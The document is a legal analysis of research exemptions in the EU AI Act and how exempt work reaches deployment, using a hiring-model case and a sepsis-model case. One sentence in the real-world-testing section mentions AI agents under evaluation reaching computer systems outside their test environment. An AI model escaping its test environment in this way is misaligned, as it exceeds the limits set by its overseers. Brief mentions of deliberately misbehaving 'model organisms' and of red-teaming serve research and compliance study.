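# Research exemptions in AI rules and how exempt work reaches deployment

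## What a research exemption is and when AI rules begin to apply

A research exemption, or carve-out, is a provision that frees research or development work from some or all of the duties a rule would otherwise impose. The European Union's 2024 AI Act has several. Similar provisions appear in American and Chinese AI rules, in copyright and data protection law, and in AI companies' own safety policies. Other rules never mention research but don't apply to most of it, because their duties begin only with a trigger, an event such as a product's release.

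AI research often produces things that other people can use immediately, such as a dataset, a working program, or a model's weights (the numerical parameters it acquires in training). Exempt work can therefore end up in a product with little or no further development. Conversion is the point at which somebody puts exempt work to a non-exempt use and the ordinary duties should begin to apply.

### From a paper to a hiring product

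Suppose a university team trains a model that ranks job applicants and publishes it with a paper. A company downloads the model and builds it into recruitment software that it sells to employers. An applicant the model ranks near the bottom never gets an interview.

The research in this case is quite ordinary, and only the sale to employers is hypothetical. *ConFit v3* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a résumé-ranking model built by researchers at three American universities and a company called Intellipro Group. They adapted Qwen3, an existing family of language models, to re-order the 20 most promising résumés for a job. A hiring company supplied the main training data, anonymised pairs of résumés and jobs, each marked as accepted or rejected. On a 100-point measure of how high the accepted candidate lands in the ranking, their best version scored 61.4, against 57.4 for OpenAI's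 GPT-5 and 57.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The team published its code.

One choice in that work shows why the later steps matter. Many of the hardest examples for the model contained résumés that looked stronger than the accepted candidate's, probably from people who had never applied for the job. Yu and colleagues dropped the hard examples, which cut the data for one stage of training from about 11,700 examples to 4,300, and the rankings improved. That is reasonable in an experiment. In a hiring product, the same choice helps determine whom a recruiter looks at, so someone should check whether it disadvantages any group of applicants.

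A rule could apply when the team trains the model, when the team publishes, when the company builds the product, or when an employer uses it on real applicants. A different person controls each step. A rule that applies at training covers the people who chose the data, but also many experiments that will never leave the laboratory. If the rule applies only at use, it falls on an employer who had no part in the training and, where the data are proprietary, as they were here, cannot inspect them.

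### The trigger in EU law

Under the AI Act, the main duties fall on the "provider" and begin at one of two events. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the exact wording of the Act's definitions.

Placing on the market means first making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of Commission guidance, lists ways to do this, including access through a programming interface, a download from a repository, a cloud service and integration into a product.

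Putting into service means supplying an AI system for first use in the EU, for its intended purpose, either to a deployer or for the developer's own use. An employer that built a tool to rank job applicants and never sold it would trigger the Act when it first used the tool to hire. This second trigger applies only to AI systems, not to general-purpose models. It is less clear how far the Act covers a general-purpose model that stays inside the company that built it, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the duties to such models when they serve internal processes essential to providing a service to others, or when they affect people's rights.

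A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A company that commissions a tool from a university and sells it under its own brand is the provider. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and each employer is a deployer.

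The Act also distinguishes AI systems from AI models. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Article 3 does not define an AI model as such, but in practice the term means the trained component inside a system. Wernick and Meding (2025) point out in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that a model becomes a system once someone combines it with other components such as a user interface, so even a demonstration on a project's website may count as a system.

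A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and others can build it into many different products. Large language models are the usual example. The European Commission adds a measurable criterion, which is that the model was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The definition in Article 3 contains its own small research exemption, because it excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before the models are placed on the market.

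The Act's duties are stricter for systems that pose more risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four risk levels. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It permits high-risk systems under demanding conditions. The two lower levels are systems with only transparency duties and systems with minimal or no risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and sets extra duties for the most capable ones.

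The European Commission gives software that sorts CVs as an example of a high-risk use. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify tools that match and rank candidates as high-risk even when recruiters can override the result, because the ranking is still a primary input to the decision. The duties for high-risk uses do not apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

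From that date the company in the hiring case will have to comply, whatever the university's position. The company is the first to supply the system if the university's release did not count as placing it on the market. Even if the release did count, the company can still take on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this happens when a third party puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

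The university's position is less certain and depends largely on what "commercial activity" means. The Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, leaves this to case-by-case judgement, based partly on how regularly someone supplies the product and with what intentions. Occasional supply by charities or hobbyists does not count, and a single upload alongside a paper seems fairly close to that. Wernick and Meding, however, favour a broad reading that would cover many researchers. They argue that many high-risk uses are in public administration, and that a narrow reading would let public bodies escape the rules. This argument seems weaker than they suggest, because a public body that builds a tool for its own use puts it into service, and under Article 3 putting a tool into service does not have to be commercial. They note that no case law settles the question.

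They also describe how researchers might avoid the high-risk duties. Because those duties apply to systems, a team could publish only the model's weights, without an interface. If that reading is right, adding a demonstration page could change a project's legal status even though its model and risks stay the same.

### Five tests for separating exempt from covered work

AI rules use five main tests to decide what is exempt, often several at once, and the AI Act has an example of each. The July 2026 changes to the Act left its two main research exclusions, Articles 2(6) and 2(8), as they were. The law firm Osborne Clarke incorporates those changes in its marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

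| Test | What decides the matter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why someone builds and uses the system | Article 2(6) excludes systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development |
| Stage of development | How far the work has got | Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before market placement or service |
| Who does the work | The developer's or user's identity, or the capacity in which they act | Article 2(10) frees individuals from a deployer's duties when their use is purely personal |
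| Size or capability | How much computing went into the model, or what it can do | The European Commission criterion of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models |
| Who can use the result | The terms on which others get access | Article 2(12) excludes systems under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules |

The university team meets both the purpose test and the stage test while it trains and measures its model. Once it publishes, it may still meet the purpose test, but it arguably no longer meets the stage test. Being a university does not exempt the team, because the definition of a provider covers public bodies as well as companies. An open-source licence does not exempt it either if the team releases a high-risk system.

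Size is the easiest of the five to measure, but it is a poor guide to harm in a case like this one. The smaller version of the model that Yu and colleagues trained has 8 billion parameters, and it ranked candidates better than an unadapted Qwen3 model with 235 billion. A threshold meant for the most powerful models would not cover it, though it might harm a job applicant as much as a larger one could.

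A developer's purpose is central to what an exemption should protect, but an outsider cannot determine it by examining the model, and it can change even when the model does not. Restrictions on access are easier to observe. *ConFit v3* came with public code, whereas its predecessor, *ConFit v2* (2025), described a plan to release its weights and full datasets privately to researchers who accepted a licence. Private release leaves a record of who has the model, but it also excludes anyone the developer does not know or does not approve.

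### Why exempt research at all

EU lawmakers gave their reasons for the exemption in Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. They wrote that the regulation should support innovation, respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of science. That right plainly covers running an experiment, but it is more debatable whether it also covers releasing the trained model. Machine-learning conferences do encourage authors to release code and models, and other researchers can hardly check a result without them.

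The more practical reason is the burden of compliance. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as the system exists, keep records of design choices and bias mitigation, secure the system against failure and attack, and document all of this. Wernick and Meding argue that researchers lack the time, money and expertise to do this, and they cite maximum fines of €15 million for breaches of the high-risk rules. Teams that want to comply also have few technical standards to follow. The European Parliament research service counted one finished standard for high-risk systems in October 2026, with the rest still in development.

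It is hard to say how much research the Act will deter. Wernick and Meding concede that universities are an unlikely target for enforcement, but they worry, plausibly, that cautious legal departments will stop researchers from publishing. They put the probability that the Act influences research above 50 percent, but they base this mainly on an analogy with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and have no count of delayed or dropped projects.

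Another reason for a research exemption is that the dangers of AI systems are harder to understand if researchers can't build or run them. To find out whether a hiring model discriminates, someone has to run it on résumés and see whom it rejects. The same is true of manipulative or emotion-reading systems, where the Act bans use as well as sale. Wernick and Meding think the Act allows very little research on prohibited systems, perhaps not much more than examining them.

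### Why exemptions cause concern

The research label is easy to claim. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act defines neither "scientific research and development" nor the "product-oriented" research with which Recital 25 contrasts it. Large companies run laboratories whose work resembles a university's, and some commentators accept that a unit such as Google Health could, in certain circumstances, count as doing scientific research. The provider's own manuals, marketing and technical documents also determine a system's intended purpose.

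Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by disclaiming high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote those uses. The guidelines are not binding and this passage does not deal with research, but the same reasoning would apply to a "research only" notice on a tool that its maker markets to recruiters.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how firms might get around the Act, points to earlier work by the legal scholar Colonna on regulatory arbitrage through the research exemption, which means arranging one's affairs so that a lighter rule applies. This is evidence that firms could use the exemption this way, but it does not establish that they have. Even Wernick and Meding, who want more room for researchers, warn against exceptions that would let commercial developers avoid a provider's duties. Interoperable Europe,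 an EU site for public administrations, reports that stakeholders have asked the Commission for more detail on how the exemptions work in practice.

A laboratory that ends an experiment cannot recall a file that other people have already downloaded. In principle, the law deals with this by placing duties on whoever turns a copy into a product. But the company in the hiring case would then have to account for training data it never saw, and the people who could explain that data may have no obligation to help, even if everyone has acted in good faith.

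Some harm also happens before release. Training can expose the personal data of people who never agreed to take part, a trial on real applicants can cost someone a job, and a system can cause an incident while its developers are still testing it. The AI Act addresses part of this concern because its research exemption, Article 2(8), does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Data protection law also applies to research. Without such protections, rules that apply only from release come too late to prevent these harms.

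## The EU AI Act's two exclusions for research

Article 2 of the AI Act sets out its scope, and two of its paragraphs exclude research. Article 2(6), the sole-purpose exclusion, covers systems and models meant only for science, and Article 2(8), the pre-market exclusion, covers work done before release or first use. In the hiring case, the university team could rely on Article 2(8) while it trained and measured its model. If the team then kept the finished tool for its own studies, it would need to rely on Article 2(6).

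### Where the exclusions came from

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal contained neither exclusion. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, added both to its negotiating position in December 2022. Its sole-purpose exclusion was close to the final version, but its other exclusion exempted research and development activity on AI systems with no end point. The European Parliament's amendments of June 2023 added an end point and kept real-world testing under the Act. They would also have let the Commission adopt further rules to prevent abuse of the exemption. The negotiators accepted the end point and the testing provision but dropped the Commission's rule-making power.

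### Article 2(6), phrase by phrase

"Specifically developed" refers to why a system was built. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Matteo Pistillo takes it to mean made to order for research, which rules out ordinary products used in a study. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, give the example of a university that buys a company's system for diagnosing lung cancer and uses it purely for research. The exclusion does not cover that system, because the company built it for the clinic. Recital 25 supports this reading, since it leaves "any other AI system" that may be used to conduct research subject to the Act. On its page *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation*, the University of Girona gives its researchers the same advice about tools already on the market.

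Many research tools are now built on commercial general-purpose models, as the résumé-ranking model is built on Qwen3. If the underlying model also had to be made for research, few of these tools would qualify for the exclusion. Pistillo points out that Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and suggests that each could qualify separately. On that reading, a research-only system falls outside the Act, while the commercial model inside it remains covered. This seems more sensible, but Pistillo calls the question open.

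"Put into service" refers to first use, so Article 2(6) concerns a finished tool in use. Meszaros and colleagues' clearest example is a university system that analyses cancer images in a laboratory and plays no part in diagnosing patients. But the phrase fits badly with the rest of the sentence, because Article 3 defines it only for systems, while Article 2(6) also applies to models.

Article 2(6) also does not mention placing on the market. Meszaros and colleagues assume that it still covers a tool placed on the market solely for research, which is reasonable if the recipients are other laboratories. Whether it covers open publication is more doubtful. Pistillo cites a 2023 paper by Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, who thought that a publicly released system would probably no longer have research as its only purpose.

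"Sole purpose" rules out any second purpose, however minor. If a hospital's research unit builds a system for diagnosing lung cancer and the hospital adopts it in routine care, the exclusion no longer applies, even if the unit goes on studying the results. The condition covers both the development and the use of a system, which causes difficulty when the two have different purposes. Meszaros and colleagues imagine developers who start work on a melanoma detector for patients, change their minds halfway, and finish it purely as a research tool. Read literally, the text seems to deny them the exclusion, which Meszaros and colleagues find illogical because the tool never affects a patient. A court could avoid that result by looking at the developers' purpose when they completed the system, since Article 2(6) does not expressly require them to have had the same purpose from the start.

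The phrase "including their output" was probably added because another part of Article 2 can extend the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU when somebody uses their system's output inside it. Without the phrase, an American laboratory that sent results from a research-only system to colleagues in Belgium might have come under the Act. But the phrase can hardly exempt every use of that output. If a doctor treats a patient based on a research system's prediction, research is no longer the system's sole purpose. The Act's application is less clear when a research system generates artificial training data that a company later uses to build a product. The product would have to comply as usual, but Article 2(6) leaves unclear whether the company must account for the system that generated the data.

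### Article 2(8) and the end of the exempt period

Article 2(8) covers "any research, testing or development activity", whatever its purpose. Recital 25 expressly includes product-oriented work, so a company that has planned from the start to sell its system qualifies just as a university does. The exclusion ends when the developer places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and exempt work must still comply with other EU law, such as data protection law.

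| | Sole-purpose exclusion, Article 2(6) | Pre-market exclusion, Article 2(8) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A system or model, and its output | The activity of researching, testing or developing |
| Permitted purpose | Scientific research and development only | Any, including building a product |
| Duration | As long as research stays the only purpose, possibly the system's whole life | From the start of the work until release or first use |
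| End point | Any use outside scientific research | Market placement or putting into service |

A project can move from one exclusion to the other. While a university is building a system to analyse cancer images, Article 2(8) covers the work. Once the laboratory starts using the finished system as a research tool, the system is in service and the university must rely on Article 2(6) instead. If a hospital then uses it to diagnose patients, neither exclusion applies.

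Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) is hardly an exception, because a provider's duties begin when a system is placed on the market or put into service, and earlier work would mostly fall outside the Act anyway. That seems right for a provider's duties. Article 2(8) is still useful to researchers, who can point to an explicit rule, and to regulators, because it states that real-world tests are not exempt.

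The exclusion also postpones some duties more than it removes them. Under Recital 25, a system that results from exempt work must still comply with the Act when it goes on the market. The provider of a high-risk system must then meet requirements on data governance and technical documentation, which concern choices the developers made during the exempt period. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether someone must then check a trained model all the way back to its origin, which they call practically impossible.

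Critics overstate the difficulty for a company that plans to sell its system, because it can keep records from the beginning. Their objection is stronger when a company adopts a university's model years later. By then the doctoral student who selected the data may have left, and Article 2(8) never required the team to write anything down.

Article 2(8) is less clear about products that change after release. A company that sells one version of a system while it develops the next can presumably treat the new version as pre-market work. But many developers update a live system continually. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned change after release that affects a system's compliance or alters its purpose, but Article 2(8) doesn't refer to this concept.

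### The separate wording for general-purpose models

Unlike Article 2, Article 3(63) exempts research through the definition of a "general-purpose AI model". The definition excludes unreleased research models, so the duties for general-purpose models do not apply to them. The practical result is close to that of Article 2(8), because both exceptions end when the model reaches the market, although recital 97 complicates this for models that a company uses in-house.

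Recital 109 is broader than Article 2(6). It would exempt people who "develop or use" general-purpose models for scientific research from the duties of model providers. Article 2(6) covers only models that were both developed and put into service solely for research. Suppose a university takes a model that a company built for sale and retrains it for a linguistics study. Recital 109 would cover the university's use, but a strict reader of Article 2(6) could object that the company didn't develop the original model for research.

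The difference matters because the articles of an EU regulation are binding and the recitals are not. According to Pistillo, reading recital 109 as a wider exemption would conflict with EU law, because a recital cannot derogate from the provisions it introduces. He cites a series of judgments by the EU's Court of Justice, from *Nilsson* in 1998 to *Secab* in 2026. The Court accepts that recitals can help interpret a rule, as it held in *Casa Fleischhandels* in 1989. A judge could therefore use recital 109 to choose between two plausible readings of an article, but not to disregard the words "and put into service" in Article 2(6).

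Recital 109 may still help researchers in a more modest way. The meaning of "commercial activity" is unsettled, so a court could, without contradicting any article, cite the recital as a reason to interpret the term as excluding a university's sharing of a model for research.

Recital 25 is not binding either. One of the main distinctions commentators use to explain Article 2(6), between scientific and product-oriented research, appears in that recital but not in Article 2.

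### What counts as scientific research

The Act does not define scientific research, which matters far more under Article 2(6) than under Article 2(8), because the latter also covers commercial development. Other EU laws offer conflicting models. Recital 159 of the GDPR says scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. If judges applied that interpretation to the Act, much corporate work would count as scientific research. Pistillo instead looks to EU chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research by scale and purpose.

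He applies those criteria to work inside AI companies. On the scientific side he puts interpretability research, the study of how a model computes its answers, and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour under controlled conditions. One of his examples is a set of small OpenAI models, similar in design to the long-outdated GPT-2, in which researchers forced most of the weights to zero to make the computations easier to trace. He puts work on the product-oriented side if it makes computer chips run more efficiently or repairs weaknesses in an existing product through further training.

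The examples are helpful, but neither criterion is reliable. Pistillo concedes that plainly scientific projects can be enormous, like the Large Hadron Collider. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a general discovery about how models learn may shape a company's next product even if nobody had a product in mind. He also suggests that "scientific research and development" in Article 2(6) may mean projects in the sciences generally and not cover research on AI itself. Under that reading, the exclusion would not cover the interpretability work he offers as an example. The reading also fits poorly with recital 25, which refers to scientific research "on AI systems or models".

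Article 2(6) sets no condition about the kind of organisation, so a corporate laboratory can qualify, though not necessarily for all its work. Meszaros and colleagues think that public or private status may be an indication, but that the deciding factor is whether the activity is exclusively scientific. Pistillo's examples include a Google DeepMind model, built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. It would be strange to deny that model the exclusion because a company helped to pay for it. But a company's laboratory will find it harder than a university to show that nobody had a commercial use in mind.

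"Sole purpose" is hardest to apply to joint projects. Meszaros and colleagues point out that some public funders require universities to work with companies, even on research with no clear application at the start, and that many funders oblige researchers to share their findings with industry. The résumé-ranking project was a typical collaboration between universities and a company. The academics may have wanted a publication and the company a better product. Article 2(6) contains no rule for deciding whose purpose counts.

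Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a research-only model would lose its exemption retroactively if a company later found a commercial use for it, or whether nobody could ever use it outside research. Both outcomes would be harsh, and the Act requires neither. Recital 25 allows for exempt work to lead to products, and applies the duties when those products reach the market or go into service. That passage concerns pre-market work, but the same approach would suit a research-only model, which would have to comply from the start of its new use. It would be harder to prove what the developers originally intended. If the commercial use follows soon after the research, a regulator may suspect that they planned it all along, and would have to work out their intentions from emails, contracts and grant applications.

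### Building a prohibited system in order to study it

Article 5, which contains the Act's bans, forbids placing certain AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains on its *Prohibited practices* page. It does not list building them. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that section 2.5.3 of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirms the exclusion for research, testing and development before release, apart from real-world tests. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, also advises that the general research exclusions still apply to practices the Act otherwise bans.

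Wernick and Meding's view that researchers may do little more than examine such systems therefore seems too strict for prototypes. A laboratory that builds an emotion-recognition system and tests it on recordings is doing what Article 2(8) describes. Their view is more convincing for products already on sale. Article 2(8) stops applying once a product is released, and Article 2(6) never applied, because the maker built the product to sell. An outside researcher who runs a banned product to study how it harms people has no obvious exclusion to rely on. The experiment may still be allowed if it falls outside the terms of the ban. The ban on emotion recognition, for example, concerns workplaces and schools, so a laboratory study with volunteers might not breach it.

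The most recent ban deals with research more directly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Its recital 12 clarifies that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate and manipulate images. Recital 13 allows for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce forbidden output, when they are assessing compliance with the ban on child sexual abuse material. But it relies on defences in national law, so a tester's legal position could differ between member states. It also concerns compliance checks, which are much narrower than open-ended research.

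### Too wide or too narrow

Liane Colonna, who teaches law at Stockholm University, argued in 2023 that the exclusion invites regulatory arbitrage. *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), an Aalborg University seminar announcement, includes an abstract of her argument. In her view, the draft Act did not account for how modern research crosses disciplines and involves many public and private organisations. She looked for gaps and contradictions that either kind of organisation could exploit to use the exemption "as a shield" against the Act's duties. A company might, for instance, leave the sensitive part of a project with a university partner and describe the whole as science. The final text still has no definition of research and no rule for mixed projects.

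The legal scholar Michèle Finck has the opposite concern, that the exclusion is precarious for scientists (*In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*, 2025). Pistillo cites her for the point that Article 2(6) does not cover many systems used for research. Bizzaro and Napolitano, who also draw on her article, fear that researchers will choose projects for regulatory safety and avoid bold or sensitive ones. They compare the Act with the GDPR, whose research provisions were meant to give scientists flexibility but, in their view, often created paperwork instead, especially for small institutions and in health research.

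Both can be right, partly because the two exclusions favour different people. Article 2(8) is broad, and a company can rely on it for years without claiming to do scientific research. It is much less useful to a scientist who has finished a tool and wants to keep using it or give it to others. That scientist depends on Article 2(6), which doesn't protect the tool if it has any purpose besides scientific research and development.

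Article 2(6) can also be both too wide and too narrow on its own, because its test depends on purpose. A company with good lawyers can produce documents that describe a purely scientific aim. A university team weakens its claim to the exclusion if it honestly records its industrial partner, its funder's demand for practical impact and its hope that hospitals will one day benefit. A narrower definition of science would hurt that team more than the company, and a looser one would make the exclusion even easier for the company to claim. It would be more useful to settle how the exclusion treats partnerships and changes of plan.

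Neither concern has much evidence yet. Colonna's abstract describes gaps that someone could exploit, and Meszaros and colleagues' scenarios are hypothetical. Bizzaro and Napolitano's position paper is based on a reading of the Act and has no data on delayed or abandoned projects. The duties for high-risk systems, which would burden applied research most, have not begun to apply.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

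The Digital Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744) took effect on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows that the Omnibus left both exclusions unchanged. The firm's mark-up of the Commission's November 2025 proposal, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), shows that the Commission had not proposed changing them either.

Lawmakers did change some of the surrounding text. They revised Article 2(2), which limits how the Act applies to AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft, and added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission relax certain high-risk duties where other product law already gives equivalent protection. The more immediate effect for research teams is delay. The rules for hiring tools and other high-risk uses are postponed to December 2027, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports a postponement to August 2028 for AI safety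 components in regulated products. Until then, a research tool that loses its exclusion is subject mainly to the bans and the transparency rules, or to the duties for general-purpose models if it is one. The Omnibus gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with the new ban on sexual imagery.

Another amendment could leave excluded researchers worse off than companies in one respect. Article 4a permits providers and deployers of AI systems and models to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. According to Recital 9 of the Omnibus, providers of high-risk systems may use this permission while they prepare to comply. A company developing a hiring product can therefore check it for ethnic bias before release. A university with a research-only tool falls outside the Act, so the permission seems not to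 apply to it, and it would need a legal basis in data protection law for the same check.

The European Commission chose to address the uncertainty about research through guidelines. In the explanatory memorandum to its November 2025 proposal, it acknowledged that stakeholders needed guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8) and promised to work on it "with priority". It mentioned pre-clinical research and product development for medicines and medical devices, where a project may take many years to get from laboratory science to a regulated product.

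That guidance had apparently not appeared by the end of July 2026. Mayer Brown's survey of 30 July covers draft guidelines on high-risk classification, guidelines on general-purpose models and final guidelines on transparency, but none on the research exclusions. The 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices cover only part of the subject and, as the Bundesnetzagentur notes, are non-binding. If guidelines on the research exclusions are also non-binding, the Court of Justice will remain free to interpret either exclusion differently.

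## Testing on real people and in live settings

Article 2(8) exempts laboratory work, but the exemption stops when a developer tests a system in real-world conditions. In the hiring case, the software company could run its unfinished tool on old applications for as long as it liked. If an employer tried the same tool on new applicants, the Act's testing rules would apply, because a poor ranking could keep one of them from getting an interview. Lawmakers explain in recital 141, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, that developers must provide safeguards because such tests can have consequences for individuals.

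Under Article 3(57), real-world testing means trying out a system for a limited period, outside a laboratory or simulation, on the task it is meant to perform, in order to gather reliable data and check whether the system complies with the Act. Under the same definition, a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it meets all the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. A developer can therefore test a high-risk system on real people before completing the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A developer who does not meet the conditions loses this exemption and may have put a non-compliant system into service.

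Meszaros and colleagues point out that the definition uses the term "real-world conditions", which the Act never defines. The definition is also hard to apply to a test that leaves the laboratory by accident, as when AI agents under evaluation reach computer systems outside the test environment.

Another gap concerns research-only systems. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that the limit on real-world testing appears in Article 2(8) but not in Article 2(6). A university that built a system purely for science could therefore argue that it may run the system in a live setting without following the testing rules. That argument would be much weaker once anyone relied on the output to make a decision about a person.

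### Testing under Articles 60 and 61

The first lawful route is a test that the developer runs itself, with a regulator's approval. The *Article 60* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu has the full conditions. The route is open only to high-risk systems, and the Act doesn't set out how to test a lower-risk system, such as an ordinary chatbot, outside a sandbox. The bans in Article 5 still apply, so nobody can use this route to test a prohibited system on the public.

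The developer first writes a testing plan that covers the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring, and submits it to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The developer must also register the test in an EU database, where entries for police and border systems are not public. If an employer or a hospital takes part, it must sign an agreement with the developer that sets out their responsibilities.

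Participants must then give informed consent. Article 61 requires the developer to tell them what the test is for, how long it will last and what inconvenience it may cause. The developer must also explain how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded, and that participants can refuse or withdraw at any time without penalty or giving a reason. This consent is separate from any consent to the processing of personal data. The only exception is for law enforcement tests that would be impossible if consent were sought. These tests must not harm the people involved, and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

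A test may last up to six months. The developer can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why, and the text doesn't require a second approval. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. An employer can reread a rejected CV, for instance, but this doesn't help the applicant much if the job has already been filled.

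If a serious incident occurs, the developer must report it and fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test. The authority can inspect without notice, and the developer is liable for any damage. When the test ends, the developer reports the outcome to the authority but receives no certificate. It can use its own data to support a later conformity assessment.

### Testing in a regulatory sandbox

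The other route is a regulatory sandbox, where a developer works on a new system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* page gives the current text. Participation is voluntary, and the developer and the authority agree on a plan that may cover training, laboratory tests and real-world trials. The authority advises the developer on how to comply and can suspend the work if it finds a serious risk that can't be reduced.

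| | Outside a sandbox (Article 60) | Inside a sandbox (Article 57) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | High-risk only | Any innovative AI system |
| Regulator's role | Approves the plan and may inspect | Agrees the plan, advises and supervises |
| Duration | Six months, plus six on notice | Limited by the plan, with no fixed maximum |
| Evidence for later approval | The developer's own results | An exit report and, on request, written proof of completed activities |
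| Fines under the Act | No special protection | None if the developer follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith |

The routes overlap, because a high-risk system tested in the real world inside a sandbox must generally meet Article 60's conditions too, although the authority can allow the test to last longer than six months.

The exit report describes what the developer did in the sandbox and the results. Regulators and the outside bodies that assess products must take it "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. The report doesn't prove compliance by itself, and the developer still has to complete the assessment.

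The sandbox's protection from fines has limited value under the Act because most of the Act's duties begin only after release, when the sandbox is over. It could matter more for data protection law, which applies from the first day of training. Article 57 also rules out fines under other laws if the authorities that enforce those laws supervised the work and gave guidance. But it is doubtful whether the AI Act can limit a data protection authority's powers in this way.

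Article 59 lets developers in a sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if the system serves a substantial public interest, such as public health, and anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. According to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), however, the processing may not lead to measures or decisions that affect the people whose data is used.

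### A sepsis model, from old records to the ward

Suppose a company and a hospital build a model that reads patients' vital signs and laboratory results and warns doctors when sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seems likely. They intend to sell it. The model would probably count as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which would make it high-risk under the Act.

The team starts with retrospective data from patients who have already gone home. It trains the model on some of the records and uses the rest to measure how often, and how early, the model would have given a correct warning. Article 2(8) covers all of this work. If the hospital has no other basis in data protection law for reusing the records, a sandbox could provide one through Article 59.

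Next the team connects the model to the hospital's live records but hides its warnings from staff. This stage, called silent running, tests whether the model works when results arrive late or contain errors. Meszaros and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, January 2026) think that silent running may well count as real-world testing. The definition depends on whether the developer is testing the system for its intended purpose, and a sepsis model that makes predictions about current patients arguably meets that description even if no doctor sees the predictions. Meszaros and colleagues think the work could still fall under Article 2(8) if the team were only checking hardware or data transfer.

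There is a reasonable case against their reading. The model's intended purpose is to warn doctors, and in silent mode it warns nobody. The testing rules mainly address the danger of changing someone's treatment, which hidden predictions can't do. The team could also get similar accuracy figures by storing each day's records and running the model on them a week later in its own laboratory, which would look like ordinary retrospective work. But the definition refers to gathering data outside the laboratory and has no exception for tests without consequences, so a cautious hospital would probably apply for approval.

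Consent would then be a serious problem, because patients with sepsis are often confused or unconscious and Article 60 does not waive consent in medical emergencies. A representative may be able to consent for some of these patients. If the team left out the rest, it would test the model mainly on less ill patients, and the results could be misleading.

In the last step, the team shows the warnings to doctors, who may order tests or start antibiotics because of them. This is clearly real-world testing, so the team needs either an approved plan under Article 60 or a place in a sandbox. Doctors can disregard a warning, which the Act requires to be possible, but they can't take back a drug that a patient has already received. The team also can't rely on Article 59 to process these patients' data, because the warnings are meant to affect their care. If the hospital later adopts the model for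 routine use, the testing ends and the model goes into service.

Until recently, Article 60 would not have covered this model because it applied only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, extended Article 60 to products covered by certain other EU laws, including medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states decide whether to allow real-world tests of another group of products, which includes cars and aircraft. The existing rules on medical trials and ethical review still apply.

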